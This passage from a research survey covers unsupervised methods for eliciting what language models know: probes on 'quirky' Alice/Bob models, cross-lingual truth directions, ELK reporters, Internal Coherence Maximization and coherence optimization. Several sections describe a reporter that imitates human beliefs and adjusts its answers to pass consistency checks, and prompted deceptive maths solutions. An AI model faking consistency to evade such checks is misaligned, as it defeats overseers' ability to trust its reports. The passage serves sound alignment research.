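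EleutherAI tested VINC-S on language models that answer truthfully when the prompt names "Alice" and make systematic mistakes when it names "Bob". (This Alice is always right, unlike the one in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments.) EleutherAI trained the probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on harder questions in Bob's prompts. Averaged over all layers, VINC-S with its best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for the PCA method and 0.63 for the difference between the mean activations of true and false examples, which requires labels.

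These differences are small, and EleutherAI describes the empirical side of the project as "largely unsuccessful". Paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". Spread turned out to be important, although the team had suspected it was useless because it lacked a principled justification. The negation term made results worse when they averaged over all layers. This fits Schouten and Bloem's finding that the confidence term contributes most to CCS's performance, and it is some evidence against the view that these methods succeed by detecting consistency.

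The test was not ideal for VINC-S because the method reads activations at the appended answer, while the fine-tuning of these models targeted the position just before it. EleutherAI also notes that Burns and others later found paraphrase invariance unhelpful in a different setting, but considers it worth trying again on more capable models, which may represent meaning more consistently.

*MechELK* (2026) measures agreement across wordings with a consistency score, the average cosine similarity between the "knowledge directions" for paraphrased queries. Directions for a common misconception could also get a high score.

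### Personas and the "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created the models with Alice and Bob in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* to test whether a probe fitted where a model answers truthfully still finds the truth where the model answers wrongly. They wrote twelve datasets of two-choice questions, each with one set of correct labels and another containing plausible errors. In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 35 + 42 = 77 and accepts 35 + 42 = 87. In the review sentiment dataset, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

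They fine-tuned eight language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, producing 96 quirky models that give correct answers for Alice and Bob's answers for Bob. They also ranked each dataset's questions by difficulty, using measures such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. They labeled the easiest quarter easy and the hardest quarter hard.

The comparison covered seven linear probing methods, five of which are trained on labels. Three of those five use the activation at the end of the prompt, before any answer. These are logistic regression, the difference between class means, and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which also accounts for the spread of each class. The other two apply logistic regression and the difference in means to contrast pairs. CCS and PCA also use contrast pairs, but need labels only to choose the sign and the layer.

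In the main test, probes trained on Alice's easy questions had to classify Bob's hard ones. Mallen and colleagues report the share of a gap that each probe recovers:

share = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is a probe's AUROC against the true labels after training on Bob's wrong labels, using the final layer in Bob's prompts. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87.

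| Probe | Uses labels in training | Share recovered, trained on Alice's easy questions | Share recovered, trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | yes | 75% | |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | yes | 72% | |
| Difference in means | yes | 69% | |
| Logistic regression | yes | 68% | |
| LDA | yes | 60% | |
| CCS | no | 54% | 15% |
| PCA | no | 54% | 36% |

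The best labelled probe reached an AUROC of 0.79. When the name changed but the difficulty didn't, it recovered 89% of the gap. These are good results for questions on which the model's output is systematically wrong. They don't depend much on the light form of fine-tuning that Mallen and colleagues used. When they retrained all the weights instead, the best probe still recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% on the same models with the lighter method.

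The main advantage of needing no labels is that a researcher can train on the questions she cares about, including hard ones and those on which the model may be untruthful. The last column shows that doing so made both CCS and PCA much worse, even though the correct labels still determined the sign. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised".

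One likely reason is that the full dataset contains more distractors. In Alice's prompts, the name never changes and the model's output agrees with the truth. Once Bob's prompts are included, a probe can learn the labelling "Yes for Alice, No for Bob" if the model combines the name with the appended answer. The probe could also learn the model's own output, which no longer always matches the truth. A penalty for changing the answer when the name changes would discourage both solutions, but neither CCS nor PCA has one.

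### What survives a change of speaker

Probes trained on Alice's prompts did not always transfer to Bob's. On Alice's prompts, a probe could reach the same accuracy by tracking either the right answer or what the model was about to output. Logistic regression mostly found the right answer in the middle layers but sometimes followed the output in later ones. Because the choice of layer mattered so much, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe achieved 95% of its best advantage over chance. CCS and PCA rarely followed the output in any layer. How well they worked for Alice predicted how well they worked for Bob, but they often didn't work very well for either.

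In the reverse experiment, which matters more for identifying truth, Mallen and colleagues trained probes to predict Bob's wrong answers in Bob's prompts, then applied them to Alice's prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either. This suggests that the model still represents something like Bob's rule when it answers as Alice. This is to be expected for rules such as "contains a positive word", which describe the text regardless of who is answering.

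Requiring agreement across speakers rules out "what the model is about to say" and "what the current speaker believes", but not "what Bob believes", which has the same value for each question whichever name the prompt contains. A probe that tracks Bob's beliefs could satisfy negation consistency and invariance across speakers while being wrong wherever Bob is.

Whether the requirement is appropriate also depends on what the prompt asks. In at least four of the twelve datasets, the question has the form "Does Bob think that this city is in the Northern hemisphere?" Taken literally, the right answer depends on the person named. The invariance penalty would therefore count against a probe that correctly changed its answer with the name.

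The user is another kind of persona. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested linear probes on cases where a model changes its answer to agree with a belief the user has stated. Probes that generalized well across five types of truth, and to most existing honesty tests, had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases. A probe fitted to all the domains together performed well, so a direction that works across all of them seems to exist, but a probe fitted to fewer domains only partly recovers it. This supports training on many speakers and situations, provided that the method uses something other than salience to choose among the features they share.

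Varied wording can also badly impair an unsupervised probe on the quirky models. In one experiment on Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues randomly assigned each question one of at least ten templates. The share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to −1%, and the share PCA recovered fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every template instead ended with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered 52% and PCA 64%. Each question appeared in only one wording, so neither method had evidence that the wording was irrelevant, a problem VINC was meant to reduce.

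Disagreement can be useful even when it's unclear which answer is true. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far new examples lay from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94 using labelled probes and 0.90 using CCS probes. Detection was weakest on datasets where the models had not learned Bob's errors well, so the method was probably detecting more than Bob's name. Such a method can detect that a model is behaving unusually, but it doesn't identify the right answer.

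### Languages

Translation changes nearly every word, so requiring agreement across languages removes more distractors than requiring it across paraphrases in one language. This requirement should exclude features tied to spelling, word order or the sound of a phrase, as well as associations that exist in only one language. If speakers of two languages tend to disagree about a historical event, it also excludes "what speakers of this language believe". It does not exclude the topic, how pleasant the subject is, or any belief common among speakers of all the languages.

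A truth direction learned in one language could contain a part that reverses in another, just as part of it can reverse under negation. In a forum discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Kretschmar suggested that the general truth direction might include the exclusive-or of "true" and "French", and so fail on French texts. If the part that reverses is as long as the part the two languages share, a probe fitted to English texts is no better than chance in French. When each text is grouped with its translation, all of the difference due to the reversing part is variation within the group, which VINC would penalise.

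Requiring agreement across languages helps only if the languages share a truth direction G. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) gives some reason to look for one in the middle layers. It plotted LLaMA3-8B's activations for 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The languages formed separate groups in the first layers, came together towards the middle and separated again at the end, though Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others. This shows that sentences in different languages have similar activations in the middle layers, but not that the model represents truth in the same way in every language.

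Detectors of hallucinations, answers that sound plausible but are false or unsupported, only sometimes transfer between languages. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested six models between English and Arabic. Detectors transferred for some models, such as Phi4-mini and Ministral, where the two languages overlapped substantially and the signal was already partly visible in each. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) trained one type of detector on English and found that it performed significantly worse in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu on all four models tested. Training on all five languages together brought performance close to that of detectors trained and tested in the same language.

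Kretschmar's picture predicts the benefit of pooled training, because a detector trained on several languages can learn to ignore F. But the detector could also have learned a separate rule for each language. Testing it on a language left out of training would help distinguish these explanations. Since these detectors needed labels, their success wouldn't show that an unsupervised method finds the same signal.

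The truth of a statement also doesn't depend on language, but a model may have learned a fact in English and not in Bengali. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) studied a 12-billion-parameter model whose answers to factual questions were inconsistent across languages. Adding context to the prompt effectively elicited the answers associated with another language, so the model often already contained the relevant information. Where information is missing in one language, the invariance penalty counts against the feature that represents the model's knowledge. A worldwide misconception may then satisfy the requirement better than truth does.

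How often this happens depends on the questions. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) evaluated twelve models on professional translations of TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. Truthfulness differed less between languages than expected, and models seemed to handle universal topics better than questions that depend on a place or time. Requiring invariance is therefore probably safest on universal topics and less safe on local facts, although misconceptions about local facts are also the least likely to be shared by everyone.

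*Truth in Contrast* (2026) uses translation invariance without labels in the second language, though it works with the probabilities a model assigns to texts rather than with activations. It measures a claim's log-likelihood under a factual condition and under a non-factual one, and treats the difference as evidence that the claim is factual. Suppose the log-likelihoods are −40 and −42 for an English claim, and −60 and −60.5 for its translation. The translation is much less likely under both conditions, but subtraction removes this effect, leaving evidence of 2 in English and 0.5 in the other language. The method is meant to transfer the stronger English evidence to the translation while allowing the translation's overall likelihood to differ.

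This makes sense if the model is most reliable in English, and the evidence was indeed weaker in languages with less training data. But any error in the English evidence carries over too. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) points out a related problem with measuring consistency between languages, which is that a model that is wrong in both still counts as consistent. It therefore takes the claims that the model gets right in English and measures the share it also gets right in translation. This avoids rewarding shared errors but requires labels.

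Transfer between languages also does not by itself show that a probe has found truth. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on English to detect whether a sentence is grammatical, and they worked to some extent in six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) also found that several languages share encodings of grammaticality. These results show that a model can represent features other than truth in a way that carries over between languages. Grammaticality itself is unlikely to mislead CCS, because both halves of a contrast pair are usually grammatical and the feature cancels out.

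### A widely shared belief

Many people falsely believe that goldfish remember things for only a few seconds. Let h be the feature "most people would answer yes". Rewording the question or attributing it to Bob doesn't change h, and neither does translating it if the misconception is common everywhere.

Adding more variants doesn't help distinguish truth from h, which tracks what most people believe. A hundred questions in four wordings, with two speakers and five languages, make 4,000 texts. Requiring every variant of a question to get the same label reduces the possible labellings from 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, but both truth and h remain among them. The two differ only on questions that most people get wrong, and they are equally consistent on those questions.

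Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021, before CCS existed. In their example, cameras watch over a diamond in a vault, and people train an additional part of the prediction model, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening there. One possible reporter is a direct translator, which translates the model's internal representation of the vault into human terms. Another is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video. If the training questions are easy enough for people to answer correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss. They differ when someone tampers with the camera so well that no person would notice.

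Paraphrasing hardly helps here, since a person who believes that the diamond is in the vault will also deny that anyone has removed it. People sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded, so paraphrases might expose a simulator that copies this inconsistency, but not one that simulates a person's considered judgement.

Christiano and colleagues consider a more demanding check for suspicious patterns across many situations. Suppose a plan contains an innocuous-looking step, X. The model predicts that X will lead to camera tampering 49% of the time and that the vault will actually stop the thief 1% of the time. People notice X but think it leads to tampering only 1% of the time. After X, the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. A person who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator attributes half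 of these cases to each.

| Reporter | Tampering | Thief stopped | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% | 6% |

The two events almost never occur together in the simulator's answers, because either one is enough to explain what the video shows. The direct translator's answers have no such pattern, so a trainer could penalise the simulator without knowing what happened in any particular case. This check tests much more than invariance, because it compares answers to different questions across different situations.

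However, a reporter could learn to pass this check as well. It could start from the simulator's answers, search for combinations of events that would look suspicious, and adjust its answers until they no longer do. This requires finding where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full prediction model many times to do that might take more computation than honest translation, but a much smaller model could be enough. Christiano and colleagues imagine one twice as large as the human's model of the world, while the prediction model is a trillion times as large. Faking consistency could then take less computation than translating.

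Christiano and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect that a reporter can cheat. If no false set of answers could pass the consistency checks, the checks alone would determine the truth. But when several stories are consistent, people usually choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. They call their argument "very far from watertight" and accept that some check might make honest translation much easier than any alternative.

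The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the state of the prediction model, in the hope that a human simulator would be less sensitive to it. But a simulator can earn this reward by using the model's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider compatible with the video, then answering as if that situation were real.

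These objections apply differently to a linear probe, which can only read features that the language model has already computed. It can't search for suspicious correlations or adjust its answers to hide them. Computing what people believe about goldfish helps a model predict human text, so a probe could realistically find a simple feature for human belief instead of truth. A version of human belief altered to pass a researcher's checks would be much less useful for prediction, so the model is less likely to compute it. Strict checks might therefore work better on simple probes than on reporters that are themselves powerful models.

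The remaining hope is that a model stores its own beliefs differently from those it attributes to people. Farquhar and colleagues considered this moderately plausible but couldn't find a property that would distinguish them. One candidate is how early each belief appears in the model's processing. Christiano and colleagues suggest favouring reporters that rely on earlier steps in the model's computation. A direct translator can report the theft as soon as the model has inferred it, whereas a human simulator needs the model's prediction of the video, which comes later. Mallen and colleagues used a similar rule to choose a layer, and in the quirky models the truth was easier to find in the middle layers than near the output.

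Christiano and colleagues also give a counterexample in which the thief first makes sure that the camera will always show the diamond, and only then decides whether to take it. The model can work out that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether that is true. A preference for early answers would favour the human simulator.

The quirky models may not be a good guide to this case either. They learned the facts before fine-tuning taught them to give Bob's answers, and such a late addition plausibly affects mostly the later layers. The model learned the belief about goldfish during pretraining, together with the facts that contradict it, so there is less reason to expect the true answer to appear in an earlier layer than the false one.

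## Letting a pretrained model judge which labelling fits together

Every consistency requirement so far leaves several labellings tied. Choosing the simplest one could break the tie, but that requires a measure of simplicity. A pretrained language model can provide one because it assigns a probability to any text, and a code built from those probabilities needs about −log₂ p bits for a text with probability p. A labelling written out as text therefore takes fewer bits if it follows a familiar idea than if its labels are random.

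### Predicting each label from the others

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues built an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) around a similar idea. ICM uses the model's output probabilities, while CCS uses its activations. Each example is a short text, such as a maths problem with a proposed solution, followed by "I think this Claim is". The label is the next word, True or False.

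To score a labelling, ICM hides one label, puts all the other labelled examples in the prompt, and records the log-probability of the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the results:

predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples with their labels)

Here xᵢ is the text of example i and yᵢ is its label. The sum is at most zero, and it is close to zero when each label is easy to infer from the rest.

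Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests. Of the 16 possible labellings, four give opposite labels to each comparison and its reverse. Two of these get one pair right and the other wrong, so the labels on honesty are a poor guide to the labels on code. The other two follow harmlessness or its exact reverse. A model that has learned what "harmless" and "True" mean should give the correct one a higher probability. ICM can therefore use the meanings of the words to choose between a labelling and its reverse, which the CCS loss can't do.

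High predictability has a degenerate solution of its own, which is to give every example the same label. After a hundred examples labelled False, another False is easy to predict. ICM therefore also counts contradictions:

score = α × predictability − number of contradictory pairs of labels

The weight α is usually 50. On maths problems and TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. Taken literally, this rules out labelling every answer True, but not labelling every answer False. When the task is to compare two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get opposite labels, which rules out both uniform labellings. Without the contradiction term, all examples almost always received the same label on Alpaca, a set of such comparisons, but this rarely happened on TruthfulQA.

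A thousand examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, far too many to score. ICM starts by labelling about eight examples at random, then adds or revises one label at a time. At each step it picks an example, gives it the most probable label given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions by trying the consistent options and keeping the best. ICM accepts any change that raises the score, and accepts one that lowers it by d with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and slowly declines. It accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and 2% of the time at the thousandth, so the search can leave a poor labelling early on but becomes more selective.

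When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately. If truth and its reverse had the same score, the search would have gained nothing by moving from the reversed labelling to the true one, so this is some evidence that the model's knowledge of the words makes the true labelling score higher.

### Results, and a concept the method can't find

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models from 2024 on different sets of labels and tested them on new examples:

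| Task | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (from the benchmark) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (from the benchmark) |
| Which response is better? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (from human annotators) |

Another test of ICM used a task that models do better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, as did using the bloggers' self-reported genders as labels. A variant of ICM also labelled training data for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. That assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

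The mistakes in the ICM labels were not random. When Wen and colleagues introduced the same number of random errors into correct labels, models prompted with those labels did worse than models prompted with the ICM labels. They suspect that the ICM labels fit the model's understanding of the task better. This helps on a benchmark, but a misconception that the model had learned would fit equally well.

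Wen and colleagues also built a task they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who prefers poems that mention the sun, generated pairs in which only one poem does, and asked which poem is better. ICM did no better than chance. The sun-based labelling follows a very simple rule and contains no contradictions, but nothing in the model connects "better" with the sun. They write that the method can't elicit a concept unless it is "salient" to the pretrained model.

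### How much simpler methods achieve

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether ICM's search is the reason for these results. They used the same four datasets with much cheaper methods, none of which computes the predictability score:

- **Random examples.** They put a few examples with random labels in the prompt. This raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA compared with no examples. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example came within a point of prompts with correct labels.
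- **Enforced consistency.** They took the model's own answers, removed contradictions by keeping the most confident answer, and fine-tuned on the result. This almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.
- **Bootstrapping.** They used the model's answers as labelled examples in the next prompt, then repeated the process. Two rounds achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

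Random labels contain no information about which answers are right, so they must help by showing the model what the task looks like. On GSM8K, they reached about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels in the prompt. So on these datasets, most of what seemed to be a search for the right concept was the model learning what the task looks like, which is easier.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found a leak in TruthfulQA. The consistency check groups responses by whether they have the same correct label. If three incompatible answers to a question are all false, the check requires them to share a label, although logic alone would allow one to be true. One obviously false answer then reveals that the other two are false, and labelling all three True looks absurd. This leak may account for part of ICM's 90.9%.

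They could not reproduce ICM's results with the official code, although they confirmed the settings with its developers. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require knowing the right answers. ICM also requires a lot of computation, because every step recomputes the probability of every existing label, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the computation.

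Training on over ten times as many examples improved models fine-tuned on correct labels by about 10 points. The low-compute unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues stress that all their datasets were favourable, with balanced labels and no feature more salient than truth. In the stress tests in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, most unsupervised methods, including bootstrapping, followed the most salient feature instead of truth.

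### Coherence as description length

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why methods like these work. They define the coherence of a labelling as

log₂ P(y₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | y₁) + log₂ P(y₃ | y₁, y₂) + …

The model predicts each label from only the ones before it, so by the chain rule of probability, the sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the labels, whatever their order. Its negative is the number of bits needed to describe the whole labelling. Language models only approximately satisfy the chain rule, since reordering the examples in a prompt can change their predictions, and nobody has a bound on the error.

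Their example concerns sauces. Suppose a model's beliefs about what one person uses are as follows:

| | Mayo on burgers | Mustard on burgers | Other on burgers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo on fries | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ketchup on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Other on fries | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Taken separately, mustard is a better guess for burgers than mayo (0.35 against 0.3), and ketchup is a better guess for fries. But mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries together have a probability of 0.175, so their coherence is log₂ 0.175 ≈ −2.51. Mayo on both is the most coherent answer, with a coherence of log₂ 0.3 ≈ −1.74.

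However, the most coherent answer isn't the most accurate on average. If a person's habits follow the table, "mayo on both" gets an average of 0.6 questions right out of two, while "mustard and ketchup" gets 0.7. Maximising coherence gives the best chance of getting every question right, which is a different goal from getting the most questions right on average.

The example also shows how coherence differs from ICM's score, in which every label depends on all the others. If the probability of "mayo on both" is reduced to 0.01 and the rest is divided equally among the other four combinations, the coherence of "mayo on both" falls to −6.64, well below the −2.01 of "mustard and ketchup". Mayo would still score higher on ICM's predictability, because mayo on burgers implies mayo on fries and vice versa, for a perfect score of 0. Mustard leaves two equally likely options for fries, and ketchup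 two for burgers, so their score is −2. Predictability doesn't account for how unlikely a pattern was to begin with, which is also why the uniform labelling is such a strong competitor in ICM. With many examples, the initial improbability of a pattern becomes a small part of the total, and Qiu and colleagues expect the two scores to roughly agree.

They find coherent answers with Gibbs sampling, a standard method that repeatedly picks one question and draws a new answer to it in light of all the current answers. Debate between two copies of a model is a special case in which the only two "questions" are the argument for a claim and the argument against it. Each copy revises its argument in response to the other. In the long run, this favours pairs of arguments that fit together well, but a good fit doesn't determine which side is right.

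### What the theory proves

The main theorem concerns a setting with N labelled questions and many unlabelled ones. It chooses the labelling with the highest accuracy on the labelled questions after subtracting a penalty for length:

penalty = √{[2 × bits + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)] / 2N}

The number of bits is −log₂ P(labelling), where P is the chosen prior, and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. Write L for log₂(1/δ). Theorem 5.5 says that for any distribution Q over labellings, if L is much larger than the average number of bits that P needs for labellings drawn from Q, then with probability 1 − δ

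accuracy ≥ A(Q) − √(2L/N) − √[(2 + o(1)) / (N × L)] × [H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)]

A(Q) is the average accuracy of labellings drawn from Q. H(Q) is the average number of bits needed to encode them with the best possible code, KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits needed if the code is based on P instead, and o(1) is a correction that vanishes as L grows. (The theorem as printed has the opposite sign in front of H(Q), but the proof gives the sign used here.) Only the KL term depends on P, so if Q is the process that generates the right answers, the bound is highest when the prior P is as close to Q as possible. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the natural choice of prior, because its training data is the largest available sample.

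They warn against reading too much into the theorem, which shows that the method maximises a lower bound on accuracy. Subtracting a positive term from any valid lower bound gives another valid lower bound, and one can then find a method that is "optimal" for that one, so such optimality matters only if the bound is tight. Even a tight worst-case bound wouldn't show that the method does best on typical problems, and they did not compare its penalty with others in experiments.

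As an invented example of how loose the bound can be, suppose the typical labelling needs 15 bits. L must be much larger than that, say 150, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵. With fewer than 300 labelled questions, the term √(2L/N) exceeds 1, so the lower bound on accuracy is negative and guarantees nothing. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take 30,000 labels.

The theorem justifies a method without labels only if maximising coherence alone works as well as maximising the theorem's penalised accuracy. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the two are equivalent in the limit if the number of unlabelled questions suits the amount of relevant data behind the prior (Conjecture 5.9). Their argument is heuristic and assumes, for example, that the total training loss grows roughly in proportion to accuracy times the number of examples. The theorem therefore doesn't establish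 that a search without labelled questions, such as ICM, will find the right answers.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the labels are true. The best prior is the one closest to the source of the right answers, but a pretrained model approximates the source of its training text, misconceptions included, and the two match only where people mostly write what is true.

### Coherence in practice

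Qiu and colleagues tested the approach on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Each of 100 runs used 100 problems and 40 rounds of sampling. In the best setting, the prompt in each round contained the current answers to 25 problems, and the model answered the other 75 again. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On 200 problems not used in the sampling, it rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

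Runs peaked at 45.9% on average, around round 20, and ended about ten points lower. Qiu and colleagues describe the later rounds as saturation, which they attribute to the limits of learning from a prompt. They also discuss overoptimisation, in which searching for ever more coherent answers makes the answers worse. Some of the apparent decline may be noise, because the 45.9% averages each run's best round, chosen using the right answers. The highest of 40 independent noisy scores lies about two standard deviations above their mean even if underlying performance never changes. The model's published score on this benchmark is 44.4%, under somewhat different conditions, so sampling may have brought out an ability that a better prompt could also have elicited.

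The theory also doesn't explain the details very well. Its version of Gibbs sampling is most accurate when the prompt contains nearly all the current answers, but putting 85 answers in the prompt gained only 2.9 points, though that setting also replaced far fewer answers per round. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes collapsed onto a narrow pattern. Qiu and colleagues reduced this by drawing half of the new answers with the original prompt.

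Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows what such a pattern can look like. They ran 2,048 rounds of sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on twelve scientific questions and four emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional answers, until the model described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers had become more alike, and so easier to predict from one another, but no more informative about photosynthesis. They say they chose a set-up in which the effect was especially clear.

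Results were better in a test with deceptive maths. GPT-5 was prompted to write honest solutions to hard problems as well as wrong but convincing ones, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters scored both. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them one at a time. But the honest solutions made one another more predictable, so the difference between their joint log-probability and the sum of their separate log-probabilities was larger. This difference made it possible to detect deception in mathematics that the small model presumably couldn't follow. However, GPT-5 was only prompted to deceive, and a model trained to do so might produce lies that fit together better.

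### When the true labelling isn't the shortest

The pretrained model's prior breaks the tie between labellings because it contains information that the consistency requirements lack. Truth is identifiable only if the true labelling is more probable under the prior than every alternative. Qiu and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the true labelling must score higher than the average labelling drawn from the prior. That isn't enough for a method that searches for the highest-scoring labelling, because it will return a false labelling if even one scores higher than the true one.

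A simple calculation, not taken from a published source, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model assigns nearly all its probability to the labels following the truth, but only 90% to its best guess on each question. Even the labelling made up of its best guesses then takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits per question to encode. Suppose each prompt also states a professor's opinion. The model assigns a probability of one in a million to the labels following the professor, but if they do, each label is certain. Labelling by the professor's opinion therefore takes log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits in total, however many questions there are.

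| Questions | Best guesses at the truth | Professor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 100 | 15.2 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 200 | 30.4 bits | 19.9 bits |
| 500 | 76.0 bits | 19.9 bits |

Beyond about 131 questions, the professor's opinion is the shorter description. If the model were 99% confident in each answer, the threshold would be about 1,375 questions. More data therefore makes the result worse, and harder questions lower the threshold. The uniform labelling has an even shorter description. If the model gives False a probability of 1/2 at first, 2/3 after one False, 3/4 after two, and so on, a hundred False labels take only log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits.

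This is another form of the salience problem. Shrivastava and colleagues made a similar comparison, testing a probe inspired by ICM's predictability score. It performed about as well as CCS, and they describe both as ways of separating the two classes by a wide margin. Qiu and colleagues also warn that using too many unlabelled questions on a narrow subject can do unlimited damage to accuracy, and they suggest using fewer questions or stopping early.

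### Why a model would encode truth at all

Truth is a short description only if it helps the model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues propose that it helps because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. After reading that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can predict the next sentence better if it expects another falsehood.

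They tested this idea with artificial sequences of two facts, such as two countries with their capitals. With probability ρ, both facts are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first fact which kind of sequence it is reading can save up to

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second. The saving is a whole bit if half the sequences are false, and 0.08 bits if 1% are.

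When 1% of the training sequences were false, a small transformer memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training steps, but a linear probe could separate true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500. The model compares the stored answer with the one in the text. If they match, they largely cancel, leaving a shorter activation vector. A normalisation step then rescales all vectors to the same length, which enlarges the remaining signal and makes the next prediction more confident. This also produces a direction that separates true from false, although the model was trained without truth labels.

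Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. It assigned a correct fact a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted its activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the correct fact generally became more probable, even after false sentences.

There is less evidence that real text has this structure. Ravfogel and colleagues counted events in news articles that annotators had marked as certainly not having happened. Two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotations record what an article says about an event, so many of these cases may be accurate reports that something didn't happen. The effect is also small. The published rates imply that knowing the status of one event gives only about 0.0003 bits of information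 about the status of another. However, an article contains many events, and other kinds of text may mix reliable and unreliable writers more.

The mechanism also tracks agreement with most of the training data, so it would label the belief that goldfish are forgetful as true if most texts repeated it. The false facts in the artificial data were random, so no false alternative was easy to describe.

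### When falsehood is predictable

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied what happens when errors follow a pattern. He trained models from scratch on maths problems that came with right and wrong solutions equally often. He then measured the right solution's share of the total probability given to it and all the wrong solutions his generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Comparing the right solution with a single wrong one would be misleading, because a model that divided half of its probability among twelve wrong solutions would give each about 4%. The right solution would then be more probable than any one wrong solution, even though the model gave right and wrong solutions equal probability overall.

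| How the training data chose its wrong solutions | Right solution's share (474 million parameters) |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one consistent false rule | 49.9% |
| From a table of errors, according to one digit in the problem | 43.4% |
| No wrong solutions | 97.2% |

Models thus favoured the right solution somewhat when the errors were unpredictable, but not when a single false rule produced them. The pattern was the same in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Models also showed no preference for original Wikipedia articles over versions with names replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan".

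The low share of 43.4% may mean that the model had moved towards the false system, or only that it was less confident in the right solution. The stored results can't distinguish the two. The right solution still received more probability than the particular error selected for the table, with 65% of their combined total.

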